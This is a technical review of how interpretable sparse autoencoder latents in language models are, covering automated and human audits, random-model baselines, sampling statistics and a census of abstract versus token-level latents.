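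Paulo and Belrose also have a philosophical reason for this test. They consider a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell activating passages from others, even if no short sentence would capture that meaning. This standard is more generous than any that requires an explanation. Simple latents also meet it easily. If a latent fires only on the word "papers", four of the passages have "papers" marked and the fifth has something else.

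### Why the strongest examples flatter a latent

A latent's activation depends on how well the model's activation vector matches the latent's encoder weights. Text that contains exactly the property the latent detects gives a strong match, and text that contains something partly similar gives a weak one. The passages with the highest activations are therefore the most likely to resemble each other.

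Suppose a latent fires 10,000 times and its activation range is divided into 11 equal intervals, with 9,000 firings in the weakest interval and 100 in each of the others. Suppose also that the explanation fits every firing in the ten stronger intervals but only half of those in the weakest. It would then fit all of the top 20 passages, about 95% of a sample with equal numbers from each interval, and 55% of a random sample of firings.

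Bricken and colleagues sampled evenly across 11 intervals, and their annotator scored each interval separately against one overall interpretation. They did this because they thought their earlier work on neurons had relied too much on the top passages, which can make a neuron with several meanings appear to have one. Sampling evenly guards against this better than using the top 20, but it can still give a much more favorable result than a random sample of firings, as in the example with invented numbers. They found that stronger intervals fit the interpretations better than weaker ones. One possible reason they give is that a latent's direction is at a slight angle to the feature the model uses, which would mostly affect weak activations.

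The choice of passages also affects the explanation itself. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations that a model wrote from the top passages with others based on passages from the whole activation range. Explanations from the top passages were more concise and better for ruling out passages where the latent was inactive, but their accuracy fell more sharply on weak activations. Explanations from the whole range covered more of it but were sometimes too broad to be meaningful. They point out that a researcher who both writes and scores explanations with top passages would never notice the difference.

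Paulo and Belrose tested whether a latent's strong and weak firings look alike. They ranked each latent's activations by strength, divided them into tenths, and gave a language model four passages from one tenth and one from another. When the four came from the strongest tenth and the fifth from the weakest, the model found the odd one 51% of the time. If most latents were simple on-off detectors with one meaning, this figure should have been close to 20%. Weak firings were not just noise, though, because the most interpretable latents kept an accuracy above 75% on them in the ordinary intruder test.

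Even the texts that activate a neuron most strongly can mix concepts. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, grouped them into five clusters by similarity, and had a model describe each cluster. One GPT-2 XL neuron, which earlier researchers had labeled as possibly having a single meaning, responded to several unrelated things, including numbers and indefinite articles. This example is a neuron, not a dictionary latent, and the method tends to find variety because it always produces five descriptions. Still, it shows that one label can cover a mixture of concepts that twenty passages may not reveal.

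### Dictionaries trained on random models

These scores measure how predictable a latent's firing is. To see whether a high score reflects something the language model learned, researchers have trained dictionaries on untrained models.

Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their one-layer model, which kept the individual weights but removed the structure that training had given them. The dictionary they trained on the shuffled model contained many latents for a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a period. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable material such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the statistics of the text alone would.

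In the automated simulation test, however, latents from the shuffled model had a higher median score than latents from the real one. To find out why, Bricken and colleagues labeled a latent "single token" if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 examples from its top interval. The shuffled model had more of these latents, and its were purer, firing on the same token even at their weakest, which made them trivially easy to predict. Among the remaining latents, those from the real model scored higher, and those from the shuffled model scored about as badly as ordinary neurons.

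Two of their other tests did favor the real model. One was the human rubric, partly because the shuffled model's latents got no points for output tokens. In the other, Claude used each latent's explanation to judge which output tokens the latent would promote. Median accuracy was 74% for the real dictionary and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled one. So evidence about a latent's effect on the output can distinguish a trained model from a random one in a case where evidence about its activations cannot.

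That result was for a tiny model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
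- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matching weights at the output;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, which was the trained model with a new random vector in place of every input token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

TopK dictionaries were trained on the residual stream at many layers, and 100 random latents were taken from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and did the fuzzing. The score was the AUROC, the probability that the scoring model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

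For the largest model, the trained version and all three random versions had overlapping scores, while the control was close to 0.5. Detection scores followed a similar pattern. In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, random versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 Anthropic report as finding that automated scores distinguished trained models from random ones. This is true of the report's test on output tokens, but in its simulation test the shuffled model had the higher median, which agrees with Heap and colleagues' own results.

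The contrast with the control suggests that a dictionary can find a direction for a word in the random models because the word still enters as the same vector each time. Random layers transform that vector without destroying its identity. Words in the control have no such consistent vector. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers may make their inputs look sparser than they were. They found some support for both ideas in small artificial examples, but don't claim to know which effect matters more.

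To see what the scores missed, they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

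Heap and colleagues also plotted entropy against the fuzzing score for individual latents in the largest model. In the random versions, latents that spread over more tokens tended to have worse scores. The trained version also had a group of latents with high entropy and high scores, which the random versions lacked. These latents fired on many different words, and an explanation still predicted them. They are the best evidence in the study that the dictionary found something the model had learned, but they are not visible in an average score.

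Entropy has limits as a measure of abstraction, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. It would be high for a latent that responds to all punctuation, which is not an abstract idea. They also calculated it from the top examples, so a latent that is narrow in its strongest activations but diffuse in its weaker ones would look narrow.

In a random sample of latents, several have explanations that sound much more abstract than their behavior. In a fully random model, one latent's top examples were Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and it fired on "Stark" in all three. The explainer described it as nouns for individuals or entities that have possession of, or authority over, something. It described a latent that fired on "small" as adjectives describing size, or nouns for things described by their size. A reader who saw only these labels might think that the random model had learned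 concepts.

A latent can earn a high autointerpretation score by detecting a single word. This makes it interpretable in the sense that the tests measure, but it doesn't show that the latent is abstract or that the model had to learn anything for the latent to exist. A dictionary's average score may include any mixture of word detectors and latents like the ones for the Golden Gate Bridge or addition.

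### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used real activations, mostly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and kept part of the autoencoder random throughout training. One version had fixed random decoder directions. Another had fixed random encoder weights, so each latent could learn little more than its threshold and decoder direction. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

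They scored 200 random latents from each dictionary with a form of detection, after excluding any that fired on fewer than one token in a million. Their abstract gives scores of 0.87 for the random baselines and 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. For BatchTopK dictionaries, which limit the number of active latents per batch of tokens, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

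The version that produced these close results could still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have up to 36% of its squared length in a learned direction, and the encoder, which decides when a latent fires, was fully trainable. The version with a random encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. So a score of 0.88 doesn't require freely learned directions, but the comparison doesn't show that a random dictionary is as interpretable as a trained one.

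Korznikov and colleagues also found that many latents in their baselines seemed abstract, such as one for words about kindness and positive traits. These examples are also curated, because they come from the best-scoring latents among the 200. Unlike the random models above, Gemma was trained, so its activations may well have contained concepts such as kindness, which even a constrained dictionary could pick up. The researchers describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

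### Real features that look meaningless

The tests can also fail a latent that represents something the model really uses. Bricken and colleagues write that they sometimes understood a latent only after a closer look. An annotator with limited time, or a model given 40 short passages, might label such a latent uninterpretable.

Some latents are easier to understand through their effects than through the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It activates where such words are likely to come next, so its activating texts have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore developed a score for how well an explanation predicts the effect of intervening on a latent. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on it. Intervention scores also differed clearly between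 a trained dictionary and a randomly initialized one. Strong interventions can look interpretable just because they force the same output every time, so Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

The model's architecture may also prevent a single latent from having a neat meaning. In a one-layer model, a latent adds to the scores of the output tokens in fixed proportions, so as its activation grows, the ratio between the probabilities of two words can rise or fall, but it can't rise and then fall. Suppose a model should make "dark" more likely than "light" at both ends of the day and less likely in the middle. One latent whose activation tracked the hour could not produce this pattern. The model would need several latents working together, and the meaning of any one of them might seem unclear when examined alone.

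Other failures come from the test's design. Paulo and colleagues used passages of 32 tokens and expected their method to do badly on latents that respond to longer stretches of text. The choice of judge also affects the results. In the intruder test, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was only 27% accurate, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Paulo and Belrose found that even Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly rated latents as less interpretable than a human did.

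## What share of randomly sampled latents is interpretable

Researchers have judged random samples of latents several times, but they haven't found a percentage that holds for sparse dictionaries in general. In small models, most latents that fire regularly seem interpretable to the people who trained the dictionaries. In larger models, the audits mainly show that latents are easier to interpret than neurons, which could be true whether the interpretable share is high or low. Any percentage also depends on which latents could be sampled, who judged them and what the judges counted as interpretable.

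### A hand audit of a one-layer model

After presenting four showcased latents, Bricken and colleagues audited the rest of the dictionary, mainly by hand because they trusted no metric more than human judgment. The blinded annotator, Adam Jermyn, was one of the authors and had helped write the 14-point rubric. Because he was the only annotator, we can't tell how much another person's scores would have differed.

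Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median latent interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about what it represented.

The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, and the median score for latent intervals was 12, so at least half of the intervals passed. The other half could all have scored 11 or all have scored 0, so based on the median alone, the pass rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The gap between latents and neurons is much clearer, because at least half of the neurons scored zero.

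This is also a rate for intervals, and converting it to a rate for latents requires another rule. Suppose a latent scores 13 in its strongest interval, 11 in a middle one and 4 in its weakest. It passes a rule that requires most intervals to score above 8, but fails one that requires all of them to. Strong intervals generally fit Jermyn's interpretations better than weak ones, so the stricter rule would probably produce a noticeably lower share. Bricken and colleagues write that some latents may have several meanings at low activations, and that not all are "necessarily cleanly interpretable".

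### Comparisons and impressions from larger models

Templeton and colleagues left stronger claims about their Claude 3 Sonnet latents, "such as most features being interpretable", to a later part of their report. There, they ran the simulation test on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, with Claude 3 Opus as both explainer and judge, and found the latents "significantly more interpretable on average". The latents also scored higher when Claude graded how well random activations matched their explanations. The researchers inspected 50 latents and 50 neurons themselves and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

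All of this is evidence that latents are more interpretable than neurons, but it doesn't establish what share of latents is interpretable. If 5% of neurons were interpretable, a dictionary would do much better than them whether 30% or 90% of its latents were interpretable. The result also depends on how hard neurons are to interpret, which the 2025 paper on transformer key-value memories disputes.

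Templeton and colleagues give one percentage for a random subset of latents, taken from their smallest dictionary. For 82% of these latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. This shows that the dictionary did not simply rediscover neurons. But the 82% is not an interpretability rate, because a latent could be unlike every neuron and still have no clear meaning.

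Gao and colleagues come closer to an absolute claim, remarking that the majority of latents in their GPT-2 small dictionaries "seemed interpretable, even on random positive activations". They present this as an impression from the project, without a sample size or a scoring rule. Judging latents on random activations is still more demanding than judging them on the top passages, as one latent they found repeatedly in GPT-2 small shows. It fires on about 20% of tokens, and its strongest activations are mostly on repetitive text, such as series of dates or chapter numbers. On its random activations, the text typically seems unrelated. Someone who read only the top passages would judge this latent interpretable, but probably wouldn't if they read random ones.

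The remark applies to dictionaries for layer 8 of a 12-layer model. The team had also tried the last layer, found the results qualitatively worse, and used layer 8 from then on. Their caveat about GPT-4's random activations doesn't imply that a large fraction of its latents are unclear, because a few latents that fire often can account for many activations.

Gao and colleagues also ran a larger automated audit, scoring explanations for 400 random latents from each of a series of GPT-2 small dictionaries. They had trouble seeing trends across widths and sparsity levels, although the scores partly distinguished the dictionaries with many dense latents.

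### Human raters on Gemma 2

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper for Google DeepMind's first large set of open dictionaries, describes a study with human raters on a more capable open model, Gemma 2 9B. The study comes from earlier work by members of the same team and compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated dictionaries. A Gated dictionary uses separate calculations to determine whether a latent fires and how strongly.

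Each dictionary had about 131,000 latents. The researchers trained them at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the model's 42 layers, and at three locations in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. That makes 27 combinations of design, layer and location. The raters found latents from all three designs similarly interpretable. A language model also wrote explanations of the latents and used them to simulate activations. The correlations between simulated and true activations were similar for the three designs.

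This is good evidence that the ratings don't depend on one particular training recipe, at least among these three. It doesn't establish what share of latents is interpretable, because raters could judge the designs equal at 40% or at 90%. Lieberum and colleagues also caution that there is no consensus on a reliable metric for the quality of a dictionary or its latents.

Their release contains more than 400 dictionaries with more than 30 million latents in total, and the researchers expect many of the latents to overlap. If dictionaries for several neighboring layers each have a latent for French text, an audit of the whole release would count that feature several times. The interpretable share of all the latents would therefore not be a share of 30 million different features.

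### Which latents belong in the denominator

Before the 2023 audit, Bricken and colleagues set aside 168 of the original 4,096 latents that never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million and had other unusual properties. This left 3,636. They suspected that the very rare group was an artifact of training. In their dictionaries, almost none of these rare latents seemed interpretable to them, while almost all of the more frequent ones did.

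Suppose 90% of the 3,636 remaining latents were interpretable, or about 3,270, and none of the others were. The same judgments would then produce three different percentages:

| Latents counted | Number | Interpretable share |
|---|---|---|
| Those that fire regularly | 3,636 | 90% |
| Those plus the very rare ones | 3,928 | 83% |
| The whole dictionary | 4,096 | 80% |

The difference is modest here because the excluded group is small. It would be much greater in the largest Claude dictionary, where about 65% of the latents were dead, so a 70% rate among alive latents would be only about 25% of the whole. In the largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead, so the same rate would be about 65% of the whole. Two reports could therefore both state a 70% rate even though one dictionary had a much larger share of interpretable latents.

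Leaving out dead latents is reasonable, since nobody can interpret a latent with no activating text, and it contributes nothing to the reconstruction. But the training method affects how many latents are excluded. Bricken and colleagues found that training for longer turned more very rare latents into dead ones, which would raise the interpretable share among alive latents without making any single latent clearer. Gao and colleagues instead revived dead latents by training them on the part of the activation vector that the active latents failed to reconstruct. In their experiments without such measures, up to 90% of latents died. Revived latents count as alive, so if they are less clear than the others, the interpretable share among alive latents falls even though the dictionary now has more interpretable latents.

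The cutoffs for dead and very rare latents also differ between teams. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire in 10 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues used 100 million. A latent that fires on average once in 30 million tokens has about a 72% chance of looking dead in the smaller sample and about a 4% chance in the larger one. Bricken and colleagues set the cutoff for very rare latents at one token in a million, while the rare cluster that made up more than half of Neel Nanda's latents lay below one in 10,000. If he had excluded that cluster and 90% of the remaining latents were interpretable, those interpretable latents would make up less than 45% of his dictionary.

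Whether to count dead latents depends on the claim. It is reasonable to ignore them when interpreting latents as they fire, but not when describing a dictionary as containing 34 million features, because that number includes them.

### What a sample of 100 can show

Even with a clear denominator, a random sample only estimates the share in the whole population. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true share in about 95% of repeated samples. A common version for percentages is the Wilson interval:

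$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents in the sample, $\hat p$ is the share of them that passed, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 70 out of 100 latents pass, the center of the interval is 0.693 and it extends 0.088 in each direction, from about 60% to 78%. The interval shrinks slowly as the sample grows:

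| Sample | Passes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 latents | 35 | 56% to 81% |
| 100 latents | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 latents | 280 | 65% to 74% |

Dictionary size hardly affects how precisely a random sample estimates the share of interpretable latents. The uncertainty from a random sample of 100 is only about 1% narrower when the dictionary has 3,636 latents than when it has 12 million. Covering a tiny fraction of the dictionary is therefore not a reason to dismiss an audit, as long as the researchers chose the latents at random.

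Small samples are much worse for comparing dictionaries than for estimating the interpretable share of one. If 70 of 100 latents are judged interpretable in one dictionary and 60 of 100 in another, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so the two shares could easily be equal. Even if all 50 latents in a sample pass, the interval extends down to 93%, so a dictionary of 12 million latents could still contain more than 800,000 that fail.

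These formulas assume that judgments are independent, but the 412 intervals in the 2023 audit are not. Intervals from the same latent share an interpretation, so they are likely to get similar scores. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgments per unit and $\rho$ is the correlation between judgments of the same unit. With about 2.5 intervals per latent or neuron and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 412 intervals would carry about as much information as 233 independent ones. The number for latents alone is smaller still, because some of the intervals come from neurons.

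### What a larger sample can't fix

Automated scoring almost eliminates sampling error, because detection and fuzzing are cheap enough to run on 100,000 latents. If 70% of them pass, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points.

Sampling more latents reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Suppose 30% of a dictionary's latents are truly interpretable, and the judge passes 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The audit would then report 27% + 14% = 41%. With 100,000 latents, the interval around 41% would be very narrow, and the true share would be far outside it. Paulo and colleagues found only moderate agreement between automated scores and human ratings, so sizeable errors of this kind are plausible.

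The automated test in the 2023 report also had a bug. Claude was supposed to put its explanation between two markers, and when it didn't, the researchers' program used its whole chain of reasoning instead, which could reveal specific words that the latent or neuron fires on. This happened for 13% of latents and 19% of neurons. Their scores were not significantly different from the others, so the bug probably didn't affect the conclusion.

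A bigger sample also doesn't turn a score into a share. In the 2023 report's test on output tokens, Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. If Claude were always right about clear latents and guessed on the others, the share of clear latents $p$ would satisfy

$$p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.74$$

which gives 48%. If it were right only 85% of the time even on clear latents, the same 74% would imply a share of about 69%. The real answers surely don't divide this neatly into knowledge and guesses, but the calculation shows that an accuracy of 74% is compatible with very different shares.

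An average detection score doesn't determine what share of latents is interpretable. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reported an average of 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. Every latent could have scored close to 0.90, or 80% could have scored 1.0 and the rest 0.5, which is chance level. With a pass mark of 0.7, the pass rate would be 100% in the first case and 80% in the second. The 0.7 mark is itself a convention, and raising it to 0.95 would lower the first pass rate to 0% and leave the second at 80%.

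The recent audits mostly use scores of this kind. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues wanted to know whether the scores could distinguish trained dictionaries or models from random ones, which doesn't require a pass rate. The 65% that Paulo and Belrose reported is the share of intruder trials answered correctly, not of latents. All three teams used small open models, the largest being Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, so these audits provide little direct evidence about dictionaries for the most capable current models.

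### Why the results have no meaningful average

None of the four most quotable numbers is the share of latents that passed a test. They are a median rubric score of 12 out of 14 (86%) for intervals, 74% accuracy on a test on output tokens where guessing gives 50%, a detection score of 0.90 for explanations, and 65% accuracy on a puzzle where guessing gives 20%. Their average, about 79%, is therefore not an interpretability rate.

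Real pass rates would also be hard to combine, because each describes a different population. Weighting dictionaries equally would give a one-layer model's 3,636 latents as much influence as 12 million from Claude 3 Sonnet. Weighting latents equally would give the small dictionary only 0.03% of the total, too little to visibly affect the average. Neither average would apply to a third model that nobody had audited. A more useful comparison would have the same judges apply the same pass mark to random latents from several dictionaries, as the Gemma 2 raters did for three designs.

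| Audit | Population | Sample | Judge | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer model, 3,636 latents after exclusions | 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons | One author, blinded | Above 8 out of 14 | Median latent interval 12, median neuron 0 |
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024, automated | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 100 latents and 100 neurons | Claude 3 Opus | Comparison of averages | Latents significantly more interpretable |
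| Templeton and colleagues, 2024, by hand | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 50 latents and 50 neurons | The researchers | Overall impression | Neurons significantly less interpretable |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024, by hand | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | No fixed sample | The researchers | Overall impression | Majority of latents seemed interpretable |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024, automated | GPT-2 small, dictionaries of several sizes | 400 latents per dictionary | Automated explanation score | Comparison of scores | Trends hard to see |
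| Rater study in Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 | Latents from three designs | Human raters | Comparison of ratings | Designs similarly interpretable |
| Heap and colleagues, 2025 | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters | 100 latents per dictionary | Llama 3.1 70B | Comparison of scores | Trained and random versions overlap in the largest model |
| Paulo and Belrose, 2025 | SmolLM2 135M | 56 latents | The two researchers | Accuracy, with 20% from guessing | 65% |
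| Korznikov and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, very rare latents excluded | 200 latents per dictionary | Automated detection score | Comparison of scores | 0.90 for trained dictionaries, 0.87 for random baselines |

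## What share of latents is token-level and what share is abstract

A latent that fires on a single word can do well on every test of interpretability, so a dictionary can have a high share of interpretable latents even if few are abstract. Most showcased latents concern landmarks, emotions, deception or other subjects that a person might want to find in a model. People who browse whole dictionaries find many more latents for words, punctuation and formatting, but how many more depends on where they draw the line between token-level and abstract latents. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest count so far. In its random sample from an ordinary dictionary, about one latent in six had an abstract meaning by its test.

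### Six kinds of latent

| Kind | What it fires on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One token, wherever it appears | "P" at the start of a word |
| Token-in-context | One token in one kind of text | "the" in mathematical text |
| Grammatical | Words with the same grammatical role | Nouns |
| Formatting | Layout, markup, punctuation or encoding | Base64 strings |
| Topic | Most of the tokens in text on one subject | A discussion of plant biology |
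| Abstract or functional | A meaning or function in different wordings | Giving up a plan and trying another |

Single-token and formatting latents are token-level, because particular characters explain when they fire. The other kinds are harder to place.

Some single-token latents may each combine several token-in-context features. When Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with very few latents, many of the latents fired on every instance of one token, such as the "P" that begins "Pattern". This looked like a bug, because the model could learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using the MLP layer that the dictionary describes. The researchers concluded that the model had several features for "P" in different contexts, which the small dictionaries merged into one latent.

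The token-in-context latent for "the" in mathematical text also fires on words like "special" and "this" when a mathematical noun phrase is about to follow. Its strongest activations suggest that it detects a common word, but its effect on the output is to make mathematical nouns such as "denominator" more likely. In a wider dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found separate latents for "the" in machine learning, which promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and "the" in abstract algebra, which promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". Someone could reasonably classify both latents by the word "the" or by subject.

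Grammatical latents are difficult to count because a category may not have a latent of its own. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, Meta's open model, on about 250,000 words of English that linguists had labeled by part of speech. Simple classifiers could recover most parts of speech from the latents, and a control that gave each word a random label suggested that the classifiers had not just memorized words. Each category depended on a small group of latents rather than a single one, and related categories shared some of them. An auditor who looked at one latent from the noun group might see it respond to an odd assortment of words and call it token-level or uninterpretable, although the group as a whole tracks nouns.

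Some individual latents track grammar. Sun and colleagues found dense latents in Gemma 2 2B whose activity depends on a token's part of speech. For small categories such as determiners, tracking grammar is nearly the same as tracking words, because a latent for "the" already covers much of the category.

A latent that seems to track formatting can also track content. Of the three base64 latents in the main 2023 dictionary, one fired mostly on letters, another fired mostly on digits, and the third had no obvious pattern. Bricken and colleagues noticed that the third latent's top examples contained strings that decode to ordinary text. A judge who saw only the strings would probably have labeled this latent as formatting or as having no clear meaning.

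Some latents, which Sun and colleagues call context-binding, are hard to classify as topic latents. They stay active over coherent stretches of text and seem to represent high-level ideas, but the idea depends on the context. Ten passages that activate such a latent, taken from different documents, might have no subject in common, even if the latent has the same function in all of them.

Wang and colleagues give an example of how an abstract latent for backtracking should behave. It should fire on "The route is blocked; let's return and try another," which describes someone abandoning a plan, but not on "Please wait by the entrance," although "wait" often appears in text where a model changes its mind. Counting the latents with such labels doesn't establish whether they pass this kind of test.

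### How the criterion changes the count

Counting latents of one kind requires turning a description like "fires on one word" into a rule. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), a latent in GPT-2 small counts as single-token if one token stands well above the rest, that word and its variants fill at least 60% of the top slots, and the token is a complete word. Only 1.48% of latents meet all three conditions. An earlier rule from Bricken and colleagues was stricter in requiring the same token to come top in all 20 examples, but looser in allowing fragments of words. Neither rule would count latents for "the" in mathematical text as a separate kind.

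A rule based on output tokens can almost reverse the usual labels. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls a latent "semantic" if the ten tokens it promotes most are similar in spelling, the model represents them as closely related, and the latent's effect is concentrated on few tokens. The paper's example is a group containing "http", "HTTP" and "https", but most people would call a latent for these strings token-level. The latent for "the" in mathematical text would probably fail the spelling condition, because "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" are spelled so differently. The share of "semantic" latents under this rule is therefore not comparable with the share of "abstract" latents in another study.

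### The September 2026 census

To find out how common abstract latents are across a whole dictionary, Wang and colleagues trained several dictionaries on layer 21 of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each had 65,536 latents and an average budget of 128 active latents per input, and each was trained on the same billion tokens of text.

From each dictionary they drew 1,000 latents at random, giving every latent the same chance. For each one, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read ten passages that strongly activated the latent, all from different documents that the researchers had not used for training. The judge didn't know which dictionary a latent came from or how strongly it had fired. It assigned one of three levels:

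- level 0 if no reusable rule covered at least six of the ten passages;
- level 1 if one surface rule alone explained at least eight;
- level 2 if one coherent meaning or function was the best explanation for at least six.

To pass, a latent needed level 2, at least six matching passages, and a pattern that no single surface rule could fully explain. Surface rules included exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, boilerplate, markup, punctuation, local syntax and the spelling of programming commands. The passages could contain related words as long as those words didn't fully explain the pattern.

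| Dictionary | What it learns to reconstruct | Passed, of 1,000 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | The activation on one token | 172 | 15.0% to 19.7% |
| Temporal | The activation on one token, with a reward for consistency between neighboring tokens | 168 | 14.6% to 19.2% |
| Mean-Chunk | The average activation over a passage | 348 | 31.9% to 37.8% |

An unusually small share of the latents, less than 0.025%, had been inactive over the last ten million tokens, so excluding these dead latents would hardly change the result.

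A share of 17.2% still amounts to about 11,000 abstract latents in the BatchTopK dictionary, far more than any report could show.

Not all of the 828 latents that failed are token-level. Some failed because a surface rule explained them, and others because the judge found no rule at all. A latent in the second group could have several meanings or a subtle one, or the judge might have missed its meaning. The census is therefore good evidence about the abstract share under one definition, but the pass rate alone shows only that the token-level share is at most 83%.

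### Would the showcased latents pass?

This census might count several famous latents as token-level. If all ten passages for the Golden Gate Bridge latent named the bridge, a surface rule would be sufficient for the judge, because names count as surface. The best evidence that the latent is abstract is its response to pictures and other languages, which would not appear in ten English passages. The 2023 latents for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64 might also be counted as token-level, since the characters identify these kinds of text.

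| Latent | Surface rule that might suffice | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | The name of the bridge | Fail |
| Base64 | Strings in one encoding | Fail |
| "The" in mathematical text | The word "the" | Unclear |
| Giving up a plan, in varied wording | None | Pass |

The table is a guess at how a judge would apply the rules, and the count is least reliable for latents like the one in the third row. All ten of its passages would be mathematical and contain "the". The judge saw no passages where the latent did not fire, so it could not check whether "the" alone makes the latent fire. The printed instructions also don't mention any marking of the token that activated the latent. A judge could therefore miss the role of "the" and pass the latent as a concept, or decide that "the" explains all ten passages and fail it. If a dictionary has many token-in-context latents, a small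 change in the instructions could move the total by several points.

The thresholds also favor a pass, because a concept needs to cover only six of the ten passages, while a surface rule needs to cover eight to earn level 1. Suppose seven passages contain the word "court" and six describe a legal dispute. The surface rule covers too many passages for level 0 and too few for level 1, so the judge may settle on the legal concept. Using strongly activating passages also favors a pass. Other choices, such as the ban on names and an instruction not to accept "generic topical consistency" as a rule, make passing harder.

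Mistakes by the judge would affect the absolute shares more than the gap between dictionaries. If the judge wrongly passed one in ten latents that have no abstract meaning and wrongly failed one in ten that do, the observed 17.2% would correspond to a true share of 9%, and the Mean-Chunk dictionary's observed 34.8% to 31%. The Mean-Chunk dictionary would still have the larger share of abstract latents.

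However, that comparison favors the method that Wang and colleagues were promoting, and they designed both the test and the dictionaries. For a separate score, they told the model that wrote explanations to treat each passage as a unit and not to look for a trigger token. This suits dictionaries that encode passages, but it is a poor way to describe a latent that fires on one word. The census rules are fairer to both, and a blinded judge reduces the risk of bias. Three other dictionaries that combined the two training targets in different proportions scored between 29.5% and 34.4%, so the gain doesn't depend on one setting. But these results all come from one model, one layer and one automated judge, and another team with human raters could get a noticeably different figure for ordinary dictionaries.

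### The tilt toward syntax

Before the census, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that standard dictionaries are biased toward shallow features. The paper opens with a latent labeled "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences", from a public Gemma 2 2B dictionary. An appendix lists more than 50 latents for "the" in another public dictionary for the same model.

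These examples are also curated, chosen because they are dull. The researchers found them by searching a set of labels for "the". The dictionary has at least 32,000 latents, so the ones on the list make up about 0.2% of it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported more than a hundred latents for "the", also a tiny share of a dictionary with at least 22,000. Such lists show that dictionaries split a common word among many latents, but they can't establish that most latents are token-level.

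Bhalla and colleagues have better evidence. They ran the last 20 tokens of exam questions through Pythia-160M and mapped the tokens under different representations, placing those with similar activations close together. They colored each map by the subject of the question, by the individual question, and by part of speech. With Matryoshka, a standard dictionary design that nests a small dictionary inside a larger one, the tokens clustered clearly by part of speech and very little by subject. The model's raw activations showed a more even mix. So the model did contain information about the subject, but it was harder to see after the dictionary had rewritten the activations.

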